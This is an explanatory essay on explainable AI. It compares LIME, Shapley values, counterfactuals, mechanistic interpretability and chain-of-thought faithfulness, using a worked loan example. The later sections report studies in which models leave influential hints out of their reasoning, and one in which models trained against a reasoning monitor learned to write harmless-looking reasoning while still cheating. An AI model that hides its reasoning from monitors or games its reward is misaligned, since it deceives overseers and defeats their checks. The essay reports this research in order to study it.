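In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, ten of the 15 interviewees tied interpretability to a model's internals, and seven called "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeable, so at least two did both.

The sample can't show how common each view is. The team contacted 94 experts and held its interviews between December 2023 and September 2024. A third of the interviewees worked at universities, and those in industry used the words more consistently than the academics. The majority's distinction also appears in applied papers. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) defines interpretability as how well a human can understand a model's internal mechanics, and explainability as the ability to give a reason for an output after the fact. However, *Interpretable Machine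 Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, says that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability, and vice versa, which makes the literature hard to follow even for specialists.

The interviewees agreed much more about tools. All 15 had used LIME, SHAP or both, but only four found their explanation methods sufficient for their purposes. Both tools are feature attribution methods, which give each input a number for its contribution to an output.

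### LIME: a simple model that fits nearby

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any model, including one whose insides nobody can see. They define an explanation as a model g, chosen from a family G that people can read, such as short weighted sums. For a model f and a case x, LIME looks for the g that minimises

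L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here Ω(g) measures how complicated g is, for instance by counting its weights. L measures how badly g matches f in the neighbourhood of x:

L = sum over z of πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² ÷ σ²)

To calculate this, the program makes many altered copies z of the original case, runs each through the model and fits g to the results. Each copy has a simplified version z′, which contains only what a reader can understand, such as which words a document includes. D is the distance between a copy and the original, and the weight πₓ is largest for the closest copies. The number σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, and so how large the neighbourhood is.

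Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a program that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and classified 94 per cent of the test posts correctly. LIME showed that one decision depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. A rough local explanation was enough to reveal a serious fault that the accuracy figure did not show. Developers can use LIME to find such faults even if Rudin is right that it only summarises predictions.

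However, a readable g cannot express everything. If a program labels sepia-coloured photographs "retro", a list of the image patches that mattered will not reveal the rule, because the colour is in every patch.

LIME's explanation of the bank's network depends on the size of the neighbourhood. Around our applicant's debt of 30 per cent, LIME should find something like the analyst's approximation, in which more debt lowers the score. For someone with debt of 8 per cent, a narrow neighbourhood would give the opposite slope, because the network's scores rise with debt there. A wide neighbourhood would mix the two patterns. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved in *Explaining the Explainer* that badly chosen settings can make LIME miss important inputs.

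The original loan formula has no such problem, because its weights are the same everywhere. If the analyst fits a weighted sum directly to income, debt and years, the best fit is the formula itself, with weights of 0.05, −0.10 and 0.20. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) showed a similar result for the standard version of LIME for tables of data. On a linear model, its explanations are proportional to the model's weights and leave out inputs that the model ignores.

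Years at the address ranks first by size of weight, followed by debt and then income. But this ranking depends on the units. If the bank recorded time at the address in months, its weight would be about 0.017 instead of 0.20 and would rank last, although every applicant's score would stay the same. A weight is how much the score changes when an input increases by one unit. It is the same for every applicant, including those the bank approves, so it can't by itself explain why the bank refused this one.

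The weights also don't necessarily describe the world outside the model. In one of Lipton's examples, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. The bank's 0.20 could depend just as much on what else the bank recorded.

### Shapley values: dividing up a difference

To explain one applicant's result, we can compare it with another result and divide the difference among the inputs. The Shapley value, from the branch of game theory that studies cooperation, was originally a rule for sharing a group's winnings among its members. SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, applies it to models by treating the inputs as the members and the output as the winnings. The contribution of input i is

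φᵢ = sum over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S runs over every group of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and n is the total number of inputs. The term v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are "present".

A simpler way to get the same number is to start with a reference applicant and replace their figures with our applicant's one at a time, noting how much the score changes at each step. We repeat this for every possible order, of which there are six with three inputs, and average the changes for each input.

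In the loan formula the order makes no difference, so each contribution is the weight multiplied by the gap between the two applicants. Take an average applicant with an income of 50, debt of 20 and 5 years at the address, whose score is 1.5. Our applicant scored −0.6, which is 2.1 lower:

- income: 0.05 × (40 − 50) = −0.5
- debt: −0.10 × (30 − 20) = −1.0
- years: 0.20 × (2 − 5) = −0.6

Debt now comes first, and the three contributions add up to exactly −2.1.

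The averaging matters when inputs interact. Suppose the bank takes off a further 0.6 from anyone who has both debt above 25 per cent and less than 3 years at the address. The extra penalty appears when we change whichever of these two inputs comes later in the order. Each comes later in half of the orders, so the Shapley value gives each half of the penalty. Debt then contributes −1.3 and years −0.9. The equal split is a convention, even if it seems fair, because neither input would have triggered the penalty alone.

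Lundberg and Lee argue for Shapley values by proving that no other additive method has three properties they consider desirable. The contributions must add up to the model's output, and a missing input must get a contribution of zero. If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, that input's contribution must not fall. The proof assumes that we have already decided what it means for an input to be missing. A loan application can't simply lack an income, so we have to substitute some value for it.

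### Compared with whom?

The stand-in comes from the reference case, and changing it can change which input comes first. For our applicant, with an income of 40, debt of 30 and 2 years at the address, the formula gives:

| Reference applicant (income, debt, years) | Their score | Income | Debt | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros (0, 0, 0) | 0 | +2.0 | −3.0 | +0.4 |
| Average applicant (50, 20, 5) | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
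| Barely approved applicant (60, 30, 0) | 0 | −1.0 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Colleague (40, 30, 10) | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | −1.6 |

Relative to the average applicant, our applicant's debt lowered the score the most. Relative to the barely approved applicant, income lowered it the most, and the two years at the address raised it. The whole difference from the colleague's score comes from the years at the address. The contributions in each row add up exactly to the gap between the two scores.

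In the row that uses zeros as the baseline, the attributions equal the formula's own terms, 2.0, −3.0 and 0.4. Listing those terms therefore compares the applicant with a hypothetical person who has no income, no debt and no time at their address, even though the list appears to describe the applicant alone. The bank would approve this hypothetical person. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and choosing zero, the mean or the median can change the attribution fundamentally.

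Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, found the same effect in a model trained on data from Lending Club, an American lender. They picked a high-income borrower whom the model would reject, with a predicted default score of 0.28. When they compared the borrower with all applicants, whose average score was 0.14, recently opened accounts explained most of the difference (0.10), while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00. When they compared the borrower with accepted applicants only, whose average was 0.05, recently opened accounts still made the largest contribution (0.11), but credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio now contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Someone who saw only the first comparison would have thought that income and debt played no part. The margins of error were below 0.001, so the change wasn't sampling noise. But this was one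 borrower, chosen because the rejection looked odd, so the example shows only that the reference can matter on real data.

Averaging over many references can hide large contributions, because positive and negative ones can cancel out. Merrick and Taly also explained one prediction of a model of hourly bike rentals. The time of day had a tiny average contribution, even though it had the largest contribution of any input in more than 60 per cent of the individual comparisons. If we compared our applicant with one person whose debt was 20 and another whose debt was 40, the contributions of −1.0 and +1.0 would average to zero.

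An explanation also depends on how one chooses to fill in missing inputs. Merrick and Taly imagine a removal firm whose model hires every man and no women, ignoring how well people lift. In the firm's data, 10 per cent of applicants are women who lift badly, 40 per cent are men who lift badly and 50 per cent are men who lift well. The model's average output is therefore 0.9. Its output for a man who lifts well is 1, so the explanation has to divide a difference of 0.1 between sex and lifting ability.

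SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee originally defined it, fills in a missing input with values typical of people who share the known ones. All the good lifters in the data are men, so knowing that someone lifts well is enough to predict that the firm will hire them. SHAP therefore gives sex and lifting 0.05 each. If we instead fill in the missing input with values from all applicants, sex gets the full 0.10 and lifting gets nothing. For someone checking the firm for discrimination, the equal split is badly misleading, much like Rudin's example about race. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two methods are guaranteed to agree only if the inputs are independent.

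Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two attributions is correct. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025), however, argues that some common ways of choosing the reference give incorrect interpretations, even of simple linear models. Its main example is the film review "plot is fun but confusing", which a language model classified as negative. With two common references, "fun" ranked among the most influential words, but it came last in the ranking the paper treats as faithful.

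Both positions are partly right. If the question is which inputs the removal firm's model uses, an answer that includes lifting is wrong. But the rows of the loan table answer different questions about the same refusal, so one row being correct does not make the other three wrong.

Merrick and Taly conclude that the person who wants the explanation should choose the reference deliberately. A student with a B+ probably wants a comparison with work that got an A−, not with every essay in the class. This in effect makes van Fraassen's contrast class part of the calculation. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) also interprets Shapley values as contrastive statements, citing Miller.

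### Counterfactuals: the smallest change

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have altered the output, rather than the contributions of input features. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this kind of explanation for people affected by automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They noted that "explanation" in earlier work usually meant an attempt to convey a model's internal logic, while a counterfactual describes how the decision depends on facts about the person. The bank could provide one without revealing its formula.

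To find a counterfactual for a case x, a program looks for an altered case x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The target output, y′, is a score of 0 for our applicant. The first part penalises altered cases that miss the target, and the program raises λ until the result is close enough. The second part, d, measures the size of the change. If we alter only one figure at a time, we get the same changes as we did using Woodward's account: debt of 24 per cent, an income of 52 or 5 years at the address.

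Which of these is smallest depends on how we measure distance. In raw numbers, the extra 3 years are the smallest change, compared with 6 points of debt and 12 thousand euros. But that comparison depends on the units again. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much the figure typically varies:

d(x, x′) = sum over k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

MAD is the median absolute deviation, and half of all applicants are within that distance of the median. Suppose it is 15 for income, 10 for debt and 2 for years. The changes then measure 0.8, 0.6 and 1.5, so the change in debt is the smallest. At a bank whose applicants had more similar debts, with a deviation of 5, the change in debt would measure 1.2. The change in income would then be the smallest, so our applicant would get different advice because of other people's debts.

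This measure also tends to produce answers that change only a few inputs, which makes them easier to communicate. With ordinary straight-line distance in raw units, the nearest approved applicant would earn about €570 more, have debt of about 28.9 per cent and have lived at the address for about 4.3 years. That answer is correct but would be awkward to put in a letter.

Wachter and colleagues show how much a counterfactual depends on the distance measure, using a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades. For one Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an entrance exam score of 28, they asked what would raise the prediction to the average. When they used straight-line distance, the answer was a grade average of 5.3, beyond the usual four-point scale, and an exam score of 28.9. When they scaled each input by its spread, the answer was 3.4 and 33.4. Both answers also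 changed the student's race to white, which showed that the network treated students differently by race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, just as the answer about debt doesn't show that income was irrelevant to the loan.

Rudin objects that the most useful change is the one easiest for the applicant, and the bank doesn't know which one that is. Someone expecting a promotion may find it easier to reach an income of 52 than to reduce their debt, and their circumstances may change while they are trying. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals for much the same reason. The bank could easily list all three counterfactuals here, but with dozens of inputs it would have to choose which to list.

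A counterfactual can serve as the reference case for Shapley values, so choosing a counterfactual is also a way of choosing whom to compare the applicant with. If we use the altered applicant, with debt of 24 and everything else unchanged, as the reference case, debt contributes −0.6 and the other inputs contribute nothing.

### Several exact answers

Machine-learning researchers often judge an explanation by its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects what the model does. Faithfulness rules out "You were refused because of your district" as an explanation of the loan decision, because that statement misdescribes the formula, no matter how well districts predict refusals. But researchers can't use faithfulness to choose between the weights, the four comparisons and the three counterfactuals, because all of them are exact. Each of the three inputs ranks first in at least one of these explanations.

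Lenders have to make this choice in practice. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses Shapley values to work out the reasons lenders give refused applicants, and takes its reference cases from real applicants in a band of passing scores. Applicants who passed are a sensible comparison for someone who didn't, but the paper acknowledges that this choice doesn't follow from the Shapley rule and that the calculation doesn't establish that it is appropriate. The method also groups related inputs, so a large contribution from a person's card borrowing could mean a high balance or a low limit, and the lender would still have to work out which to name.

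The choice of comparison gives a lender some control over the reasons it reports. A bank that expected complaints about its address criterion could compare our applicant with the barely approved one, who had only just moved, and truthfully report that our applicant's time at the address had helped. An applicant who knew only that the calculation was exact could not tell that the colleague with ten years at one address had got the loan for that reason alone.

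## Explaining a network's internals, and a model's account of itself

LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals depend only on which outputs a model gives for which inputs. The bank could be using either of two programs to score applicants. One adds up the three terms of the formula, so for our applicant its running total is 2.0, then −1.0, then −0.6. The other starts from the average applicant's score of 1.5 and adjusts it for each difference in income, debt and years, so its running total is 1.0, then 0.0, then −0.6. Both give every applicant the same score, so we can't use attributions or counterfactuals to find out which one the bank uses, and have to examine the program's intermediate steps.

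Researchers in mechanistic interpretability explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts and their effects on each other. Large language models have also made another kind of explanation common, in which the model itself writes out reasons for its answer.

### Features and circuits

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. In their terms, a feature is a property that the network encodes, such as the presence of a curve in an image. A circuit is a set of features, linked by the network's weights, that performs a task.

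A well-known result describes how language models continue a repeated pattern. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. After "ABABA", it should predict "B". Catherine Olsson and colleagues described the mechanism in 2022, and Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) summarise it in *Mechanistic?*. It involves attention heads, the components that draw on earlier parts of the text. When the model reaches the last "A", some heads locate an earlier "A", and other heads working with them attend to the token after it, "B". The model then predicts "B". In a text that has already mentioned a "Vienna court", the same mechanism would favour "court" the next time "Vienna" appears.

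This explains the prediction in terms of parts that researchers can locate and switch off. A complete explanation would also cover how the model recognises that the text is a repeating pattern, and how attending to the earlier "B" leads it to predict another "B".

Features are often hard to find because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. In the bank's network, a single neuron might respond both to high debt and to a recent move. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for separating such mixtures by rewriting the network's activity as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Debt and the recent move might then come out as separate features. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that anyone who uses the tool assumes that features add up in this way and are rarely active. The tool may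 still produce a tidy list of features even if the network stores information differently.

### Model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by the explanations it produces, which must meet four conditions.

A model-level explanation covers only the network, not the software around it. A language model's network only outputs probabilities for the next token, while other software picks a token, supplies instructions and runs tools. In the bank example, the network gives the applicant a score of −0.6, and a separate rule refuses applicants who score below 0. A model-level explanation therefore covers how the network produced the −0.6, but not the rule.

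"Ontic" comes from the Greek for "being". *Evaluating Explanations*, the companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), uses it to mean that explanations refer to real entities within the model. The analyst's approximation, 2.4 − 0.10 × debt, probably fails this condition, because nothing inside the network has to correspond to the 2.4. The first paper instead describes ontic explanations as consisting of real entities, which is closer to Craver's view that explanations are parts of the world and can't be right or wrong. The companion paper's wording suits the field better, since researchers write their explanations down and sometimes get them wrong.

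A causal-mechanistic explanation follows an unbroken chain of causes from input to output. It can't rely on a correlation, a general law or a purpose, so "the heart is for pumping blood" wouldn't qualify. Read strictly, the requirement for an unbroken chain also excludes the account of "ABABA", which has gaps.

Finally, a falsifiable explanation makes predictions that could turn out wrong. Suppose a researcher claims that a pattern of activity in the bank's network represents debt. If the researcher changes that pattern to the one for a debt of 24 per cent, the score should change accordingly. If the score stays at −0.6, the network isn't using the pattern, even if the pattern closely tracks applicants' debts.

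This definition leads to a stricter kind of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. If the bank uses the program that starts from the average applicant, the formula's three terms are a behaviourally faithful explanation of it, but not an explanatorily faithful one, because the running totals differ.

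None of the four conditions for a valid explanation requires anyone to understand it, so validity does not depend on the reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do accept that the best explanation depends on what its reader already knows and wants to do with it. Someone who has to guarantee that a system is safe, for instance, needs more precision than someone who wants to make a crude adjustment.

### What people mean by "mechanistic"

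Few researchers use the word this strictly. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses of "mechanistic interpretability". The narrowest covers research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network, and a broader one covers any study of a network's internals. Some people use the term for any work by one particular community of researchers, and others use it for all research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

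Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, when most interpretability research was about image classifiers. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from the usual method, which was to highlight the pixels that mattered most. The researchers who took up the idea then moved on to language models, whose internals others had been examining for years, and "mechanistic" began to indicate whom an author knew. Neel Nanda wrote in a popular guide that the field "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper to which he credited the technique. As the newcomers attracted money and students, established researchers adopted the label too. Some mechanistic researchers now use highlighting methods, which Olah had wanted to distinguish from the study of circuits.

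A reader therefore can't assume that a paper with "mechanistic" in its title makes a causal claim. Even researchers who use the word in the same sense disagree about what to look for inside a network. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that philosophers can help with such questions. They give the example of "feature", which sometimes means an internal component and sometimes the thing it represents. In the bank's network, a researcher could use the first sense to ask where debt is stored, and the second to ask whether the network represents debt at all or only something correlated with it.

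Williams and colleagues also question whether a network has one true set of parts. Depending on its settings, a sparse autoencoder may find one broad feature, such as "debt", or several finer ones, such as "card debt" and "mortgage". Many researchers treat this as a sign that they haven't found the real features yet. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the true one, and that the best division depends on whether one wants to predict, control or understand.

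The view that the right explanation depends on your purpose is convincing for explanations at different levels, because they can all be true, but it doesn't help when explanations contradict each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a case in which two teams studied the same algorithmic task and produced apparently valid explanations of the same model, with mechanisms that could not both be right. Researchers then need a reason to reject one of them, and their purpose doesn't provide it.

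### Three ways to read a model's reasoning

Language models can also give explanations in ordinary sentences. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. Developers train newer "reasoning models" to do this at length, often in a separate text that users may not see.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers could compare a model's account with its internals. Jack Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Some of its features worked like a lookup table, with entries such as "add something near 36 to something near 60", and others did addition. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

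Whether the model's explanation was good depends on what we wanted from it. It was wrong about what caused the answer, but it was fine as a justification, because carrying the one does show that the sum is 95. The explanation itself can't have caused the answer, because the model wrote it afterwards.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can be a cause of the answer, a report of how the model reached it, and a justification for it. Suppose the bank has a language model assess applications, and our applicant's file contains a note from a manager who wants to refuse the loan. The model writes that debt of 30 per cent is high, and recommends refusal. The text may be a cause of the recommendation, since the model takes in its own words as it continues writing. It is a misleading report if the model would not have recommended refusal without the manager's note. It may still be a good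 justification if debt of 30 per cent is a reason to refuse.

People easily confuse an explanation of a network's internals with a model's account of itself. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), people accepted written reasoning as an explanation because models that write out their steps answer more questions correctly and because the text looks like real reasoning. But the additional correct answers show at most that writing out the steps helps the model.

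Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by changing the reasoning. When they cut it short or insert mistakes, the answer often stays the same. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that still answers 12 for the square root of 144 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12", presumably because it can find the answer another way, such as from memory. The written reasoning may matter more on harder problems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) observes that prompting a model to think out loud increases the share of the relevant computation that takes place in language. If a model can't solve a problem without writing down the steps, its answer has to depend on them.

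### Whether the text mentions what influenced the answer

To test whether a model's written reasoning reports what influenced its answer, researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one of the options. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Yanda Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

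Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints included a professor's opinion, a previous answer and a leaked answer key. When a hint changed the model's answer, Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9 per cent. Across all models, the acknowledgement rate was lowest for hints that gave a previous answer, at 35.5 per cent. Model family and training method predicted the rates better than model size did.

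These figures depend partly on who or what decides whether a text acknowledges a hint. Young found that the choice of classifier could shift a rate by up to 30 percentage points, which makes small differences between models meaningless but probably can't explain the whole gap between 40 and 90 per cent. A model's rate can also differ greatly between types of hint. Young cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent.

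It also matters whether one reads the thinking text or the visible answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the two in 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the wrong answer that a hint suggested.

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Both texts | 32.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

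DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the highest acknowledgment rate in the other study, mentioned the hint in its thinking but left it out of its visible answer in 92.5 per cent of cases. Someone who read only the answers would have thought it one of the least open of the 12 models, although it would have seemed the most open to someone who also read its thinking.

The method was cruder this time. A program searched for keywords such as "professor", "source" and "pattern", so text about a voltage source in a physics question could count as a mention of the hint. Some models might also have chosen the same wrong answer without any hint. But false matches would hardly explain why OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had keywords in 93 per cent of its thinking texts and in none of its 819 answers. A visible answer is mostly written to justify the conclusion to the reader, and a leaked answer key is a poor justification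 even if it strongly influenced the answer.

### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

Barez and colleagues conclude that chain of thought on its own is not an explanation. They want an account of why and how the model produced its output, and they set four conditions for a faithful one. Each step must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, the text must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. They call the four jointly necessary, but also say that soundness isn't strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly. They are right that it isn't required, since if a model refuses a loan for a bad reason, a faithful report has to include that reason.

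They also expect the problem to last. A network does many things at once, while a text sets out one line of reasoning, so even a well-meant summary leaves out things that affected the answer. Attempts to train models to be more faithful have only partly succeeded.

Many researchers treat the text as an accurate account of what the model did. The team used a language model to sort 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, based on excerpts. It classified 217 as relying on the text to show what a model was actually doing. Among medical papers, it classified 14 of 35 this way.

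Some defend chain of thought on the grounds that people rationalise too. Barez and colleagues answer that we can check people's accounts against documents and other evidence, whereas users often don't check a chain of thought this way. They add that we are free to inspect a network's activity in ways that would be unacceptable with a person's brain.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave the best reply to the July 2025 version of the paper by Barez and colleagues. They argue that a text can leave out a hint and still be accurate about the rest of the model's reasoning, which would make it incomplete rather than unfaithful.

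One study tested three small models on three sets of questions with three kinds of hint. The usual test labelled at least 80 per cent of the reasoning texts unfaithful. The researchers then replaced each of those texts with three dots to see whether the answer changed. It changed more than 20 per cent of the time in many settings, and 60 per cent of the time in one, so a good share of the "unfaithful" texts had affected the answer.

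They also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the text. At our bank, the hint would be the manager's note. Let p be the probability that the model recommends refusal:

direct effect = p(note, old reasoning) − p(no note, old reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no note, new reasoning) − p(no note, old reasoning)

The old reasoning is what the model wrote without the note in the file, and the new reasoning is what it wrote with the note. Suppose the model refuses 30 per cent of the time with the old reasoning and no note. Adding the note but keeping the old reasoning raises this to 45 per cent, a direct effect of 15 points. Swapping in the new reasoning without the note raises it from 30 to 70 per cent, an indirect effect of 40 points, even if that reasoning never mentions the manager.

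When the hint was a professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three models on all three sets of questions, using only texts that didn't mention the hint. So those texts influenced the answers and weren't just added after the model had settled on one. This is evidence that chain of thought helps cause the answer, but Barez and colleagues mainly doubt that it accurately reports how the model reached that answer. If the manager's note leads the model to write a one-sided case about debt, and that case leads to the refusal, the text has a large effect, but the applicant still doesn't learn about the manager.

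Another of their results is weaker than it looks. They let the models try each question many times and estimated how often at least one of several attempts would mention the hint. For one model and the professor's hint, the figure rose to nearly 90 per cent with 16 attempts, which they take as a sign that the texts were incomplete. However, a model that mentioned the hint in only 13 per cent of independent attempts would reach about 89 per cent in 16 tries, and the applicant gets only one letter. For the other two kinds of hint, extra attempts made little difference to the small models.

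The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues don't require a chain of thought to describe every internal computation, and they recommend that people keep using chain of thought for communication and monitoring, alongside other checks. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that every chain of thought is faithful. The papers differ mostly on how much an omission proves.

A model's written reasoning can be very useful to someone monitoring it, even when the text is incomplete. If a model writes that it is going to cheat on a task, that is a good reason to investigate. Text that doesn't mention cheating is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Barez and colleagues cite work by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which written reasoning exposed models that were cheating. When Baker and colleagues made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, models learned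 to write harmless-looking reasoning and cheat anyway.

### Who could use each kind

The senses make different choices about what to explain, what counts as an explanation, whether it needs a recipient and how to test it.

| Sense | What it explains | What counts as an explanation | Recipient | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | The network's computation | Real parts and their causal steps | Not required; usually researchers | Change a part and compare the result with the prediction |
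| Written reasoning as a cause | How the text affects the answer | A step in producing the answer | Not required | Change or remove the text |
| Written reasoning as a report | What influenced the answer | A true account of the influences | Whoever oversees or questions the model | Plant an influence and look for it in the text |
| Written reasoning as a justification | Why the answer is right | Good reasons for it | Whoever has to accept or check the answer | Check the reasons |

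Williams and colleagues place mechanistic interpretability among explanations for theorists rather than the general public. The bank's developer could use a circuit to find out why the network gives low scores to people who have never borrowed, but the applicant could do very little with it.

A model's written reasoning is easier to understand than an explanation of its internals. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that people can read it without technical expertise, but may trust it because it sounds plausible even when it misrepresents how the model reached its prediction. For some purposes, this misrepresentation hardly matters. A doctor who receives a correct diagnosis with textbook reasons can check the reasons, even if the model copied the diagnosis from a similar case.

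The refused applicant needs more than that. In the Austrian phone case, the European court required an account of the procedure actually applied. A sound argument about debt would not meet that requirement if the real reason for the refusal was the manager's note. An applicant given that argument might pay off some of the debt, reapply and be refused again because the note was still in the file.

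## How human-computer interaction defines explanation: an answer a person can use

The applicant whose file contained the manager's note needed a true account of the refusal and needed to know what to do about it. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, start from the second need. They usually count something as an explanation if it answers a person's question about a system, and they judge the answer by what the person can understand or do afterwards.

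### From intelligibility to eight questions

In 2001 Victoria Bellotti and Keith Edwards wrote about context-aware systems, which sense a person's situation and act on it. For example, a phone might silence itself because its owner seems to be in a meeting. Such guesses are often wrong, since sensors can't detect what people intend. They wanted these systems to be intelligible, so that users could see what information a system had, where it came from and what the system was doing with it. The phone's owner could then notice the mistake and turn the ringer back on. The other half of their argument was about accountability, and *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, lists their paper under that topic.

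Brian Lim and Anind Dey divided intelligibility into types of question in 2009. All of them make sense for the loan.

| Type | The applicant's question | An answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What did the bank look at? | Income, debt and years at the address |
| Output | What can the system decide? | To approve or refuse |
| Why | Why did it refuse me? | Debt took off 3.0 points, and income and address added only 2.4 |
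| Why not | Why didn't it approve me? | Debt was 6 points above the level that would have been low enough |
| How | How does it decide? | It adds up three terms and approves any score of at least 0 |
| What if | What if I earned 45? | With debt still at 30 per cent, the score would be −0.35, so it would still refuse |
| Certainty | How sure is it? | The formula doesn't show this |
| Control | How can I correct it? | The formula doesn't show this either |

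The bank could answer the question about certainty only with records of how often people with similar scores repaid, and the one about control only with a procedure for complaints, because it could not answer either by inspecting the model.

Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, apply the same idea to machine learning. They build on a list of users' questions that they compiled from earlier interviews with 20 designers of 16 AI products. What people ask depends on their reasons for asking, the decision they face and how far along they are in using the product. Under the proposed process, a bank would collect applicants' questions before choosing a method that can answer them, such as feature attribution or counterfactuals.

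Machine-learning researchers mostly started from methods instead. In 2018, Ashraf Abdul and colleagues mapped the research on explainable systems, using 289 core papers and 12,412 papers that cited them. They analysed which topics occurred together and who cited whom, and found some fields closely connected and others mostly isolated. According to Liao and colleagues, Abdul's team urged HCI researchers to test explanations in real systems and to make more use of cognitive science. A citation map can show that two groups rarely cite each other, but to find out whether either had the wrong idea of explanation, someone had to compare the methods with what people expect.

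### What people expect from an explanation

Miller made that comparison in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017; journal version 2019), after surveying more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller complains that most AI researchers rely on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He calls a display of causes "causal attribution", and says it isn't necessarily an explanation. By that standard, a letter listing 2.0, −3.0 and 0.4 would give the applicant material for an explanation but leave them to work out the explanation themselves.

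Miller's best-known finding is that explanations are contrastive, as van Fraassen also held. Miller calls the alternative a person has in mind the "foil", which can be a different outcome, person or time. Suppose the bank approved our applicant last year with a score of 0.2, when they had the same income, debt of 20 per cent and one year at the address. If the applicant asks why the bank approved them then and refuses them now, the answer is that their debt rose, since the extra year at the address counted in their favour.

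Applicants seldom state the foil. Miller suggests that a system could fall back on a normal case, so that a patient diagnosed with glaucoma would hear how they differ from typical people without it. A bank could similarly compare the applicant with a typical approved customer. That is a reasonable default, but asking the applicant would be safer, because the bank otherwise has to guess the foil, and the earlier comparisons showed that a different reference applicant can change which input ranks first.

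People also explain an event by selecting a few of its causes, not by listing them all. Miller describes a story about a fatal car accident, only a few paragraphs long, in which psychologists counted more than 20 events and 30 causes. People choose partly by looking for what was unusual. When the space shuttle Challenger exploded, "faulty seals" was a better explanation than "oxygen in the atmosphere", because there is oxygen at every launch.

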